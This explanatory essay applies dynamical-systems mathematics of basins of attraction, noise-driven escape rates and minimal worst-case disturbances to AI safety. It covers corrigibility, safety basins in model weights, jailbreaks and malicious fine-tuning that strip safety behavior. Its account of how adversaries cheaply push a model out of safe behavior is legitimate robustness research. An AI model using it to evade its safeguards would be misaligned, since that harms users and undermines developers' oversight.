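# Adversarial worst-case disturbances versus random noise in leaving safe behavior

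## Safe behavior as a basin of attraction

AI safety researchers sometimes describe a well-behaved AI system as sitting in a basin of attraction, a region where it returns to its usual behavior after a small push. The term comes from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how things change over time under fixed rules. Random noise can push a system out of its basin, and so can an adversary who searches for the smallest push that will do it. Engineers use different mathematics to measure resistance to each, and a system that withstands random noise well may do badly against an adversary.

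The state of a small sailing boat is the information needed to predict what it does next, which for rolling is roughly the angle at which it leans and how fast that angle is changing. When a gust tips the boat, the weight of the keel and the shape of the hull bring it back upright. Past a certain angle, the same forces roll it the rest of the way over, and it settles upside down, where many hulls float stably. Upright and capsized are both attractors, meaning sets of states toward which the system moves and near which it then stays. The basin of attraction of the upright attractor is every combination of angle and speed from which the boat rights itself if left alone. The basin boundary separates those combinations from the ones that end in a capsize. A boat that leans only slightly may already be outside the basin if it is swinging fast.

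*Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (Morr, Kuehn and Datseris, 2025) defines a basin of attraction formally for a system whose state x evolves according to dx/dt = f(x). An attractor A is a set that the system approaches from every starting point in some neighborhood around it, and the basin B(A) is the set of all starting points from which the system converges to A as time goes to infinity. The attractor can be a single point, a repeating cycle or a chaotic set of states. This breadth is useful for AI, since a model that behaves safely does many different things and doesn't settle into a single state.

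However, requiring only that the system return "as time goes to infinity" allows any excursion on the way back. Under this definition, a model that hands over a dangerous recipe and then resumes refusing has never left its basin. Morr and colleagues address this by defining a finite-time basin, which contains only the starting points from which the system gets close to the attractor before a deadline, because a long interruption can be catastrophic even if the system recovers. For AI, one would often want a stricter condition, such as a list of states that the system must never enter.

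### Corrigibility

In *Corrigibility* (2017), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano applied this picture to the long-run behavior of AI systems, claiming that corrigibility "marks out a broad basin of attraction towards acceptable outcomes." An AI is corrigible if it accepts correction and helps its overseers fix it. Some writers use the word narrowly, for an AI that respects its off switch. Christiano uses it more broadly to include helping people find out whether they built the right AI, keeping them informed about its behavior, and leaving them in effective control of their resources.

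Christiano argues that an agent generally prefers to build other agents that share its own preferences. If an AI has a distorted copy of what its overseer wants and helps build its successors, the distortion persists in the next generation and may grow. A corrigible agent instead prefers to build agents that share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only approximately, it knows enough to tell that the overseer would want the approximation improved. A range of slightly wrong starting points therefore leads toward the same place, and the designers only have to get close enough. Christiano contrasts an AI project that walks along a balance beam, where any slip is fatal, with one that walks along the bottom of a ravine.

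Much depends on whether the key predictions about what people want are easy to make. Christiano thinks they are, because an AI does not need a detailed model of human values to work out that people want a machine to stop when they press the off button, or that they object to being misled. His claim excludes AIs that cooperate only because they happen to share their overseer's long-term goals. A slight divergence in those goals turns such an AI and its overseer into opponents, and there is no basin to draw the AI back to safe behavior.

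Christiano concludes only that people can build AI in which *probable* errors and perturbations get corrected. He grants that some "small" changes, in the space of all possible minds, would undoubtedly send the agent over the edge of the ravine, and he describes the task as keeping the likely successors inside it. His claim is about typical disturbances, and an adversary has no reason to choose a typical one. He also says that learned corrigibility does not by itself protect against failures of robustness. Others doubt the claim even for ordinary errors. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues that testing will miss the flaws that matter most, and *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) asks whether the overseers' own values would converge.

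### Three places where a push can act

Christiano's argument concerns successive AI systems, but a disturbance can also act on a single one of today's language models, through its weights or its prompt. The basin picture fits some of these cases much better than others.

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and together they determine how it responds to any input. The state here is the full list of weights, so a model with eight billion weights is a point in a space of eight billion dimensions. While developers are still training the model for safety, the training provides a real restoring force. It repeatedly moves the weights in whatever direction reduces the model's errors on safety examples, and if something shifts the weights slightly, further training tends to bring the safe behavior back.

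Developers freeze a model's weights at release, and if somebody later changes them, nothing moves them back. A deployed model therefore has no basin of attraction in weight space in the proper sense. When researchers use the term, they mean a region of weights within which the model stays safe. Peng and colleagues measured such a "safety basin" in 2024, and *HarmRLVR* (2025) describes it as safe under small random changes and sharply unsafe beyond a threshold. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) use the word in the same way for a family of defenses that try to place a model where its alignment survives any change up to a fixed size. They add that, because the weights are frozen, the defender acts only once, before release, while the attacker controls every update afterward.

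A boat rights itself after each gust, so a thousand small, well-spaced gusts may do no more harm than one. Frozen weights have no such restoring force, so the effects of successive disturbances accumulate. A thousand equal steps in one direction move the weights a thousand times as far as a single step. A thousand independent random steps of the same size partly cancel, and typically move them only about 32 times as far (the square root of a thousand).

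A prompt is the text that a model receives, and it does not change the model's weights. The state in this case consists of the conversation so far and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes from that conversation to produce each new word. Something like a restoring force may exist here even though the weights stay fixed.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, looked for one in conversations where language models played the part of customers with a fixed goal. At each turn they measured how far the model's predictions had departed from those of a stronger reference model, GPT-4.1, which had the original goal in view. Their yardstick was relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Writing D for this departure, they fitted the change from one turn to the next with a straight line:

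change in D = a + bD + noise

When b is negative, large departures tend to shrink, and the drift stops on average at D = −a/b. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, that level was 20.4, and it fell to 17.6 when the experimenters inserted reminders of the goal. Across the models they tested, the departures leveled off, although they are usually expected to keep growing.

This result is suggestive, but it does not establish a basin of safe behavior. The experiment tracked loyalty to a customer's goal and did not test refusals. The resting level is also far from the reference model. The negative slope is fairly weak evidence, since measurement error in D would also produce one. Finally, no one in these conversations was deliberately trying to push the model out of a basin.

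*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) may offer more direct evidence from inside the model. It mapped the activations of Llama 3 8B Instruct along a direction associated with refusing. When the model answered a harmless request, its activations at each word or word fragment lay in a basin, in many cases with a second, shallower basin toward refusal. When the request was harmful, the activations lay in a deep basin of refusal, often with a shallow one toward compliance. If small errors in the activations shrink as the computation continues, as the word "error-correcting" implies, then a frozen model has a restoring force of its own, at least over the span of a response.

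A conversation only gets longer, so it cannot return to an earlier state the way a boat can, but some feature of it may return, such as the tendency to refuse. The effect of a prompt is also temporary, because a new conversation with the same model starts without it, unless the system stores notes between conversations.

In the case Christiano had in mind, the state is the dispositions of one generation of AI, and each time step is the building of the next generation. The restoring force comes partly from engineers, who test a model, find faults and fix them. A corrigible model helps with this work or at least does not obstruct it. A disturbance might be a flaw in the training data, a badly chosen objective, or deliberate tampering by somebody with access to the process.

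Nobody has specified the rule by which one generation's dispositions produce the next, and there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two sets of preferences, so "near" and "broad" can't yet be quantified in the basin analogy. Christiano calls his own account "not at all formal." The pull back toward safe behavior also depends on detecting faults, because a fault that no test reveals won't be corrected, however willing the model is to accept correction.

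### Noise, adversaries and budgets

A disturbance is any outside push on a system's state, inputs or weights. Random noise is a disturbance drawn from a fixed distribution that does not depend on the system's weak points. Waves hitting a boat are one example. For a language model, typos in a prompt come close, as do the small rounding errors from storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory. The randomness in how a model picks each next word also fits if the definition is stretched slightly.

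An adversary uses information about the system to choose a disturbance meant to push it out of the basin. A person on deck who shifts their weight in time with the roll may capsize a boat that has survived much larger waves, because each push adds to the last. Some disturbances are neither adversarial nor random. A company that trains a model further on its own customer records does not intend to damage the model's safety, but the resulting changes are far from random, and Zloczower and colleagues cite earlier work in which benign training of this sort weakened safety.

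A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists weapon-building instructions as an example of such output. A jailbreak acts through the prompt, so anyone who can type to the model can attempt one.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model on additional data, and malicious fine-tuning is fine-tuning intended to remove the model's safety behavior. In the OpenAI study *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) also use "malicious fine-tuning" for training that makes a model more capable in dangerous fields such as biology.

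A budget limits how much an adversary can do to a system. It might be measured in energy, the size of the largest single push, queries to a model, training steps, or money, depending on the system. The budget is separate from what the adversary knows. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) treats knowledge as its own dimension in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. White-box attackers have full knowledge of the system, black-box attackers have little or none and can perhaps only send queries and read the answers, and gray-box attackers fall in between. NIST concedes that the white-box assumption is very strong, but says the main reason to make it is to test a system against the worst case. The taxonomy lists the attacker's capabilities separately, such as access to the training data or the model itself. A budget limits how much the attacker can use those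 capabilities.

Wallace and colleagues describe their simulated adversary's knowledge and budget separately. The adversary understands machine learning well and can collect specialist data on harmful subjects. It can afford computing time worth millions of dollars, but not the cost of training a comparable model from scratch. Zloczower and colleagues give their attacker full access to the weights and vary only the length of training, which isolates the effect of the computing budget. They also repeat a warning by Carlini and colleagues that there are few realistic situations in which an attacker can run 100 iterations of an attack but not 1,000. Withstanding 100 iterations is therefore weak evidence that a defense works.

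Knowledge and budget trade off against each other. An attacker who can see the weights may compute a damaging disturbance directly, while one with only a chat window has to use queries to find the weak points. A claim that a system withstands a certain budget is therefore incomplete without specifying how much the attacker knew. Random noise is the extreme case, since it can have a lot of energy but uses no knowledge of the system.

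Morr and colleagues define two measures of how well a system withstands a single push, one for random pushes and one for the worst case. Basin stability is the probability that a starting point drawn from a given distribution lies in the basin, so that the system returns to the attractor. The minimal critical shock is the smallest displacement from the attractor that can prevent a return. A basin that is wide in most directions but has one stretch of boundary close to the attractor can have high basin stability and a very small minimal critical shock. Real disturbances recur, however, and an adversary can divide a limited total disturbance among many pushes and time each one. Assessing any system that is supposed to stay safe therefore also requires knowing how often noise causes it to escape and how much total disturbance an adversary needs to drive it out.

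## Random noise and the rate of escape

Random noise that never stops will eventually push almost any system out of its basin, so the useful quantity is the time this takes. The escape rate is the probability of leaving per unit of time. If the rate is constant, the mean escape time is one divided by the rate. For example, a system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving each day lasts about a thousand days on average.

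Mathematicians usually start from this equation:

dX = b(X) dt + √ε dW

X is the state of the system, and b(X), the drift, is the velocity the system would have if nothing disturbed it. For a boat, the drift includes the righting effect of the keel and hull. The term dW is the random push during a very short time dt. Pushes at different moments are independent and follow a bell curve centered on zero. The number ε sets the strength of the noise. Dongre and colleagues' equation for drifting conversations has much the same form, with one turn of conversation as the time step.

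### How unlikely each path is

Noise drawn from a bell curve has no maximum size, so it could in principle push the system along any path, including straight out of the basin. Around 1970, Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell worked out how unlikely each path is when the noise is weak. Yan (2026), in *Basic introduction to Freidlin-Wentzell theory*, gives a short version of the argument.

Suppose that during a short step of length Δt the state moves with velocity v, although the drift alone would have given it velocity b. The noise has to make up the difference, so √ε ΔW = (v − b)Δt. The bell curve assigns a push of size ΔW a probability proportional to exp(−|ΔW|²/2Δt), and substituting for ΔW turns this into exp(−|v − b|²Δt/2ε). Pushes in separate steps are independent, so their probabilities multiply and the exponents add up along the path:

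probability of a path ≈ exp(−S/ε), where S = ½ ∫ |dx/dt − b(x)|² dt

S is the action, half the time integral of the squared push needed to follow the path. A path that drifts with the flow has zero action. Any path that leaves the basin has to go against the flow for a while, so its action is greater than zero. The sign ≈ here means only that ε times the logarithm of the probability approaches −S as ε goes to zero, so the probability may include multiplying factors that the formula omits.

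The quasipotential of a state is the least action needed to reach it from the attractor, with no limit on the time taken. When ε is small, a slightly lower action makes a path far more likely. At ε = 0.01, a path with an action of 0.5 is about 22,000 times as likely as one with an action of 0.6. Escape therefore depends almost entirely on V, the lowest value of the quasipotential on the basin boundary.

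To get from V to a waiting time, Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, divides time into windows of equal length and treats each one as an attempt to leave. The chance that an attempt succeeds is roughly p = exp(−V/ε). After a failed attempt the system falls back toward the attractor, so the next attempt starts more or less afresh. On average it takes 1/p attempts to succeed, which gives

mean escape time ≈ exp(V/ε)

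This formula doesn't include the system's starting point within the basin, because the system falls back to the attractor much faster than it escapes.

As ε shrinks, the system's exit point also concentrates around the point on the boundary that takes the least disturbance energy to reach. Even noise unrelated to the system's weak points therefore tends to push it out at the weakest one, though only after a very long time.

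Berglund also cites a proof that escape times follow an exponential distribution when the noise is weak. A system that has survived for a long time is then as likely to escape in the next interval as a new one, so a single constant rate can describe it. But the mean escape time can give a false sense of security, because about 63% of systems escape before it, and about 1% escape within the first hundredth of it.

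### A worked example with two wells

A standard test case is a particle sliding in the landscape U(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2, which has valleys at x = 1 and x = −1 and a hilltop between them at x = 0. The drift points downhill, so b(x) = −U′(x) = x − x³. Suppose the particle starts at x = 1 and the right-hand valley, with basin x > 0, is the safe one. The valley floor is at height −1/4 and the hilltop is at height 0, so the barrier is 1/4.

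For a landscape like this one, V has a simple form. Expanding the square in the action gives

S = ½ ∫ (dx/dt − U′)² dt + 2[U(end) − U(start)]

The integral can't be negative. It is zero if the particle climbs at each point exactly as fast as it would have slid down, so the cheapest climb is the slide played backward. The least action is then twice the barrier, and V = 1/2. (The slope vanishes at the valley floor and at the hilltop, so a perfect climb would take forever, but a climb of finite length can come as close to 1/2 as one likes.)

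Freidlin and Wentzell's result gives only the exponent. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Kramers had found the factor in front of it in 1940, for systems that slide downhill on a landscape:

mean time to cross ≈ 2π / √(U″(valley) × |U″(hilltop)|) × exp(2 × barrier/ε)

The curvature of the landscape, U″, is 3x² − 1 here. It equals 2 at the valley floor and −1 at the hilltop, so the factor in front of the exponential is 2π/√2, or about 4.44, and the mean time to cross into the other valley is about 4.44 × exp(0.5/ε).

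| Noise strength ε | Mean time to cross into the other valley | Mean time to leave a flat interval of the same half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 660 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 98,000 | 20 |
| 0.025 | 2.2 billion | 40 |

These are approximations. Berglund gives an exact integral for one-dimensional systems, which yields a first crossing time of about 730 instead of 660. The time until the particle first touches the hilltop is about half as long, since a particle at the top is as likely to slide back as to go over. Both corrections are small compared with the effect of the exponential. Mixing notations can cause a larger error. Many authors, including Berglund, write the noise as √(2ε) and so have exp(barrier/ε) in the formula. Putting ε = 0.05 from the equation above into that version would give 660 time units instead of the correct 98,000.

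The right-hand column of the table shows escape times without a restoring force. A particle that starts in the middle of a flat interval, one unit from either end, wanders out after 1/ε time units on average, so halving ε doubles the time. In the valley, the first halving in the table multiplies the time by about 150, and the second by about 22,000. The restoring force provides this exponential protection by pulling the particle back after each partial escape, before the next begins. No such force acts on the frozen weights of a released language model, so if random changes to them kept accumulating, the flat interval would be the better comparison.

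Most real systems don't move downhill on any landscape, and some keep circulating as energy flows through them. Freidlin and Wentzell's theory still works for these systems, with the quasipotential in place of the landscape. *Generalisation of the Eyring-Kramers transition rate formula to irreversible diffusion processes* (Bouchet and Reygner, 2015) also extends the factor in front of the exponential in the escape rate to these systems.

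Yan gives an ecological example with two stable mixtures of a resource and its consumers. One mixture recovers from a small disturbance about twice as fast as the other, yet in a long noisy simulation the system spent over 64% of its time near the slower one. When a system has two attractors and the noise is weak, it spends more of its time near the attractor that is harder for the noise to dislodge it from, and the speed of recovery from small pushes doesn't measure that difficulty. The noise in this simulation was too strong for the theory to apply exactly. Similarly, an AI system's quick return to good behavior after mild provocation wouldn't show that it is hard to dislodge from that behavior.

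### One large kick

Some disturbances are single events, such as a fault on a power line, and for these an escape rate is the wrong tool. Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, introduced basin stability, the chance of returning after one random kick:

basin stability = ∫ 1_B(x) ρ(x) dx

where ρ is the probability distribution of the state just after the kick, and 1_B(x) equals 1 inside the basin and 0 outside it.

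A simple model of the Amazon illustrates the need to measure more than how fast a forest recovers from small losses. Above a critical level of forest cover the forest regrows, and below that level it dies back to savanna. As the climate gets drier, the critical level rises, so the forest's basin (the range of cover from which it regrows) shrinks. But the speed at which the forest recovers from a small loss stays the same, so anyone watching only that speed would see no warning before a large clearance tipped the forest into savanna.

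In the double well, a kick drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 leaves the particle in its basin unless it pushes the particle more than one unit to the left, so the basin stability is about 97.7%. Doubling the height of the whole landscape keeps the hilltop at x = 0, so the basin stability does not change. But the barrier is now twice as high, and at ε = 0.1 the mean time to cross rises from 660 to about 49,000. Basin stability depends on where the boundary lies, while the escape rate also depends on the strength of the restoring force along the way.

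If kicks are rare, one can estimate a survival time from basin stability. Schultz, Hellmann and colleagues show in *Bounding the first exit from the basin* (2017) that the chance of staying in the basin through n well-separated kicks is roughly the basin stability raised to the power n. If the basin stability is 97.7%, the particle has about a 10% chance of lasting through 100 kicks. The same arithmetic applies to a language model with a small chance of failing at each attempt, if the attempts are independent.

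The kicks have to be far enough apart for the system to return close to its attractor between them. Schultz, Hellmann and colleagues also simulated a driven pendulum whose kicks were each too small to cause an escape, so its basin stability was 100%. When the kicks came in quick succession, the pendulum had no time to settle, and it soon left its basin.

### What sampling misses

One can estimate basin stability without mapping the basin by drawing N kicked states at random, simulating each until it settles, and calculating the share that return. If the true share is S, the standard error is √(S(1 − S)/N). Menck and colleagues note that 500 simulations bring it below 0.023. The formula doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, which is a great advantage for systems with thousands of variables.

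By the same formula, rare failures require far more simulations. Measuring a failure probability of one in a million to within 10% takes about 100 million simulations. If 500 simulations all return safely, the failure probability could still be as high as 0.6%.

Zhang and Strogatz (2021) showed in *Basins with Tentacles* that random sampling can miss stable states. They simulated a ring of 83 identical oscillators, each of which adjusts its timing toward that of its two neighbors. The ring has many attractors. In one of them all the oscillators move in step, and in the others the timing shifts steadily around the ring and makes a whole number of full twists. None of ten million random starting points led to the stable states with between 9 and 20 twists. Each of those states survives small pushes, but its basin is too small for random starts to hit.

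Sampling close to an attractor misses nearly all of its basin's volume, which lies in long, thin tentacles that wind far away. A random straight line from the attractor leaves the basin, crosses other basins and later re-enters the first. Earlier researchers had estimated the size of these basins by moving away from each attractor until they reached a boundary, then treating the basin as a cube of about that width. Zhang and Strogatz calculated that such cubes would together fill no more than 10⁻³⁴ of the space of possible states. In *The tentacles landscape*, Groisman (2026) has since proved that basins have this tentacle structure in a closely related ring of oscillators.

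Basins in systems with many dimensions don't always have tentacles. In a model of oscillators that also move around, *Rare but stable* (2026) found basins that consist only of a compact core. Past a certain size of kick, the system never returned. Finding the shape of a basin therefore requires testing both small and very large kicks.

Riddled basins are worse, because every point in a riddled basin has pieces of another basin arbitrarily close to it. The outcome of a simulation may then depend on digits that the computer has rounded away. Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016), in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, repeated their estimates at different levels of numerical precision. For a pendulum whose basins have fractal boundaries, individual runs sometimes ended at different attractors, but the share of runs reaching each attractor barely changed because the errors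 roughly canceled out. In a system with riddled basins, the estimates changed by up to 50%, with no systematic trend as precision increased, and drawing more samples doesn't fix this. Schultz and colleagues suggest running the estimate at two levels of precision and distrusting it if the results differ by more than the sampling error.

Escape rates are difficult to sample because escapes take so long to occur. A direct simulation of the double well at ε = 0.025 would typically have to run for about two billion time units to see one escape. Calculating V avoids this wait, which is a large part of its appeal, because it requires finding the least-action path without simulating the noise until it follows that path.

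### What an escape rate assumes

The calculation requires a known noise distribution, and small errors in the noise strength greatly change the result. Suppose the random pushes are typically 10% larger than the engineers believe. Since ε is proportional to the square of the pushes' typical size, the true ε is 21% higher than their estimate. If they estimated ε as 0.025 in the double well, the true mean time to cross is about 67 million time units instead of the 2.2 billion they calculated. For a system with an estimated V/ε of 40, the same mistake makes the calculated mean time about a thousand times too long. The error grows with V/ε, so longer estimated lifetimes are less reliable.

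The escape rate depends on the shape of the noise distribution as well as its width. Escapes depend on very unusual runs of pushes, and a bell curve that fits everyday noise may fit these badly. Yan discusses systems driven by many small, separate events, such as chemical reactions, for which the bell-curve approximation makes fast excursions look rarer than they are. An escape rate calculated that way would be too low, and the error might never appear in ordinary operating data.

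The noise must also be weak, since the theory is exact only in the limit as ε goes to zero. At any real noise level, a route that needs more forcing overall may account for most escapes if it is wide enough to include many more paths. Yan cites simulations of a fluid between two sliding plates in which the flow became turbulent by a route other than the one needing the least forcing. AI systems present a more basic difficulty, because nobody has written down the drift and the boundary needed to calculate V. Researchers usually count how often a model fails instead.

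Finally, the noise has to be independent of the system's weak points. The derivation multiplies the probabilities of successive pushes, which is valid only if no push depends on where the system is heading or on what would damage it most. Basin stability rests on a similar assumption. Menck and colleagues say that it "contains no information on the external perturbations that may affect it," and users have to supply the distribution of kicks.

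Choosing where random kicks land makes them somewhat more like an adversary's. In *Multi-node basin stability in complex dynamical networks*, Mitra, Choudhary and colleagues (2016) extended basin stability to kicks that hit several parts of a network at once. They suggest using it to study attacks on particular parts, but in their own calculations they picked the parts at random. Even with chosen targets, the size and direction of each kick would still be random.

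The direction of the noise also affects V. In the general version of the theory, noise may be strong in some directions, weak in others and absent in the rest. A direction without noise has infinite action, so an unprotected stretch of boundary in that direction adds nothing to the escape rate, although an adversary may be able to push that way.

Under weak noise, the system takes a long time to escape because random pushes are very unlikely to line up along a path out of the basin. An adversary who knows such a path and can supply the disturbance it requires pushes the system along it deliberately. The escape time then no longer includes the factor exp(V/ε), so the 2.2 billion time units in the table don't indicate how long the system will stay in the basin.

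## The cheapest way out and the adversary who searches for it

An adversary who wants to drive a system out of its basin adds a push u(t) of their own choosing to the drift:

dx/dt = b(x) + u(t)

Suppose the adversary's push has limited energy, measured by ½ ∫ |u|² dt. The energy needed to follow a given path is then the path's action, so the least energy that gets the system to the basin boundary is V, which also sets the exponent of the mean escape time under weak noise.

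Forgoston and Moore (2017), in *A primer on noise-induced transitions in applied dynamical systems*, explain why the two problems coincide. With bell-curve noise, the most likely run of noise that ends in an escape is the one with the least energy, which is also the one an energy-limited adversary would choose. Yuan, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal control for sampling the transition path process and estimating rates*, accordingly treat escape as a problem in optimal control, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system with the least effort. When the noise is equally strong in all directions, the optimal control at each state pushes in the direction in which the quasipotential rises fastest, with a strength equal to its slope.

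Rare random escapes therefore concentrate near the path that this adversary would pick, but the wait for one is much longer. In the double well at ε = 0.025, noise takes about 2.2 billion time units on average to carry the particle into the other valley. An adversary needs an energy of just over 0.5, and with 0.502 can push the particle over the hilltop in about five time units.

In a simulation with time steps of 0.01, noise of this strength delivers about 1.25 units of energy per time unit, more than twice what the adversary needs in total, and shorter steps increase that amount. But nearly all of this energy goes into pushes that cancel each other out.

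### Three budgets in the double well

The escape threshold is the smallest budget that allows some disturbance to drive the system out. It depends on what the budget limits. In the double well, the thresholds for energy, amplitude and a single kick are different.

The energy threshold is 0.5. The climb that uses the least energy is the slide in reverse, so the push has to cancel the drift and supply the same speed in the opposite direction. The push is therefore twice as strong as the drift at every point, and it peaks at about 0.77 where the slope is steepest.

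An amplitude budget limits how hard the adversary can push at any moment, but not for how long. The particle escapes only if the push can exceed the drift everywhere along the way. The drift x − x³ is strongest at x = 1/√3, where it equals 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. If the budget is smaller than this, the particle stops partway up the slope, however long the adversary pushes. A slightly larger budget lets it escape, but slowly. A constant push of 0.4 takes about 17 time units to bring the particle to the hilltop and uses about 1.4 units of energy, nearly three times the minimum. This adversary cannot follow the minimum-energy path, which needs a push of 0.77.

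A single kick moves the particle instantly, so the drift has no time to act. Only the distance to the boundary matters, and the threshold is a kick of length 1.

The energy threshold thus depends on the height of the barrier, the amplitude threshold on its steepest slope, and the kick threshold on the distance to its top. A change to the system can raise one and lower another. Suppose engineers redesign the double well so that it is twice as wide and its barrier is 1.5 times as high:

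| Budget | Original double well | Wider and higher version | Flat interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Amplitude | 0.385 | 0.289 | 0 |
| Single kick | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The new version is safer against an adversary with limited energy and against a single kick, but a weaker steady push now gets the particle out. Which version is more robust depends on what limits the adversary.

The last column covers a system with no restoring force. Moving a particle one unit across a flat interval in time T takes an energy of 1/(2T), which an adversary can make as small as they like by taking longer. The frozen weights of a released language model also have no restoring force. Limits on energy or amplitude therefore constrain an attacker little unless time is limited too, and it is more natural to limit the total distance the weights move. The defenses that Zloczower and colleagues describe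 use this kind of limit, since they aim to survive any change of weights up to a fixed size.

### Pushes of limited strength

In *Intensity*, Meyer and McGehee (2022) generalized the amplitude threshold to a measure called the intensity of attraction. They consider every state that the system can reach from its attractor under pushes no stronger than r. The intensity is the largest r for which these states stay within a closed, bounded region inside the basin. In one dimension, it is the strongest drift that the adversary has to overcome.

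They illustrate it with two model populations that both settle at a size of 1. The first grows at the rate x − x² and the second, below a size of 1, at the rate sin(πx)/π. Both recover from small disturbances at the same speed and have the same basin, since any population above zero grows back. A single cull would have to remove every individual to wipe out either one. But the intensity is 0.25 for the first population and about 0.318 for the second, so a steady harvest of 0.28 would drive the first to extinction but not the second. Measuring the basin or the speed of recovery wouldn't reveal this, because the difference lies in how fast the populations grow at intermediate sizes.

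With more than one variable, an adversary may also gain by changing direction partway. Meyer and McGehee give the example dx/dt = −x, dy/dt = −2y, with pushes of strength up to 1. No constant push can take the state beyond the ellipse x² + 4y² = 1, but an adversary who pushes in one direction, waits, and then switches direction can move the state outside it. Testing a system with constant pushes alone may therefore make it look safer than it is.

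The intensity also depends on how one measures a push with several components. In another of their examples, the basin ends at a diagonal line, and the intensity is 0.25 if the limit applies to the overall length of the push. If the limit applies to each component separately, the adversary can use both at full strength and escape with a limit of about 0.18.

This measure is useful partly because it is robust to errors in the model. Meyer and McGehee prove that if the true drift differs from the modeled drift by less than the intensity everywhere, the real system still has a corresponding attractor, though perhaps in a slightly different place. An escape rate is much more sensitive to small errors.

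### The smallest fatal kick

An adversary who can kick the system only once looks for the smallest kick that moves it from the attractor to outside the basin. Morr and colleagues call the size of this kick the minimal critical shock. Halekotte and Feudel (2020), in *Minimal fatal shocks in multistable complex networks*, calculated it for models of ecosystems and of a power grid. They first tried random kicks and kept the smallest one that the system didn't recover from. They then held its size fixed and turned it toward the direction that carried the system farthest from its desired state. Next they made the kick slightly smaller, and they repeated the turning and shrinking until the system recovered. A run may end at a local minimum, a fatal kick that no small adjustment can improve on even though a smaller one exists elsewhere, so they ran the search many times and kept the smallest result.

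The smallest fatal shock was calculated for models of 59 real networks of plants and their pollinators. In each model all the species can coexist, but a large enough shock can cause some to die out. In a network from Morant Point in Jamaica, a small branch of species depends on the rest through a single link. The smallest fatal shock reduces the species in this branch and slightly *increases* many of the others, which compete with the branch. All ten species in the branch then die out. A random shock would rarely combine so many small changes in the right way. In networks where many specialists depend on one generalist, the smallest fatal shock falls mostly on the generalist.

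Their model of the British power grid has 120 nodes, half of them generators and half consumers, and 165 transmission lines. The smallest fatal shock slows the seven northernmost nodes and speeds up several others. Only one line connects these seven to the rest of the grid. Five of the seven are consumers, so the line already carries a heavy load, and the shock overloads it. (The researchers assigned generators and consumers to the nodes at random, so this is probably not the weakest line in the actual British grid.)

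The length of the shock gives a single number for comparing systems, as basin stability does. Its direction also shows which part will fail, and engineers could use this to decide what to reinforce. The local minima are useful too, because each one shows another weak spot. In four of the five that Halekotte and Feudel present for the grid, the weak spot is a single line that joins an outlying part of the grid to the rest.

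The smallest kick that reaches the basin boundary may cross it far from where weak noise would. Kerswell, Pringle and Willis (2014), in *An optimisation approach for analysing nonlinear stability*, give an example with two variables, in which the attractor is at (0, 0) and the basin boundary is the horizontal line at height 1. The smallest kick goes straight up to (0, 1). Any state on the boundary then slides along it to a saddle point at (10, 1), which attracts states on the boundary and repels states on either side. Sliding along the boundary requires no noise, so no other boundary point can be reached with less noise than the saddle. Weak noise therefore pushes the system out near the saddle, about ten units from where the kick crosses.

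This example also shows that tests with small pushes can mislead, because a system's behavior close to its attractor is a poor guide to the shape of a boundary some distance away. The tiny push that grows most is directed 48 degrees above the horizontal, while the easiest way out is at 90 degrees.

### From one kick to continuous pushing

A single kick and a continuous push look like separate problems, but Lecoanet and Kerswell (2018), in *Connection between Nonlinear Energy Optimization and Instantons*, showed that they are two ends of one problem. Suppose the adversary divides a period of length t into n equal intervals and gives one kick in each. Spreading a kick of size δ over its interval, which lasts t/n, takes a push of strength nδ/t. The energy of that push is ½(nδ/t)² × t/n, or (n/t) × ½δ². Adding up all the kicks gives

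energy of the push = (n/t) × (sum of ½δ² over the kicks)

Lecoanet and Kerswell therefore define the budget as n times the sum of ½δ². With n = 1, the budget is the energy of a single kick, and minimizing it gives the smallest kick that causes escape, which fluid dynamicists call the minimal seed. As n goes to infinity, the budget becomes the action, apart from a constant factor, and minimizing it gives the minimum-action path, or instanton.

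They tested this on the Swift–Hohenberg equation, a standard model of how patterns form. With their settings it has four stable states: a flat one, one with a patch of two bumps, one with a patch of three, and one with bumps everywhere. They calculated the cheapest way to get from the flat state to bumps everywhere, using different numbers of kicks:

| Number of kicks | Sum of kick energies | Sum multiplied by the number of kicks |
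|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.335 | 0.335 |
| 2 | 0.273 | 0.547 |
| 5 | 0.270 | 1.350 |
| 500 (one per time step) | 0.006 | 2.977 |

The middle column shows a weakness in a rule that limits the sum of the squared kick sizes but not the number of kicks. An adversary who splits one kick into 500 needs less than a fiftieth of the sum that a single kick requires, and the required sum falls toward zero as the number of kicks grows.

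The best pair of kicks resembles the instanton in having two stages. The first kick pushes the system toward the state with two bumps, and the system's own dynamics make those bumps grow. The second kick adds bumps on either side, and the dynamics then carry the system the rest of the way. Lecoanet and Kerswell, who tested only one equation, suggest that an adversary may need about one kick for each basin the system has to leave on the way. If so, a few well-timed kicks can achieve most of what continuous control would.

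### How often a search finds the best disturbance

To find these kicks, Lecoanet and Kerswell fixed a budget and started with random disturbances. They simulated the system forward, then ran a related equation backward in time to find how a small change to each kick would alter the outcome. They adjusted the kicks accordingly and repeated the process up to 200 times. If the system reached the target state, they lowered the budget and tried again.

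How well this worked depended on the target. For the state with two bumps, most random starts led to the same smallest kick. For the state with three bumps, only 18 of more than 600 starts did. At that rate, about 3%, someone who tried 20 starts would have a 54% chance of missing the smallest kick.

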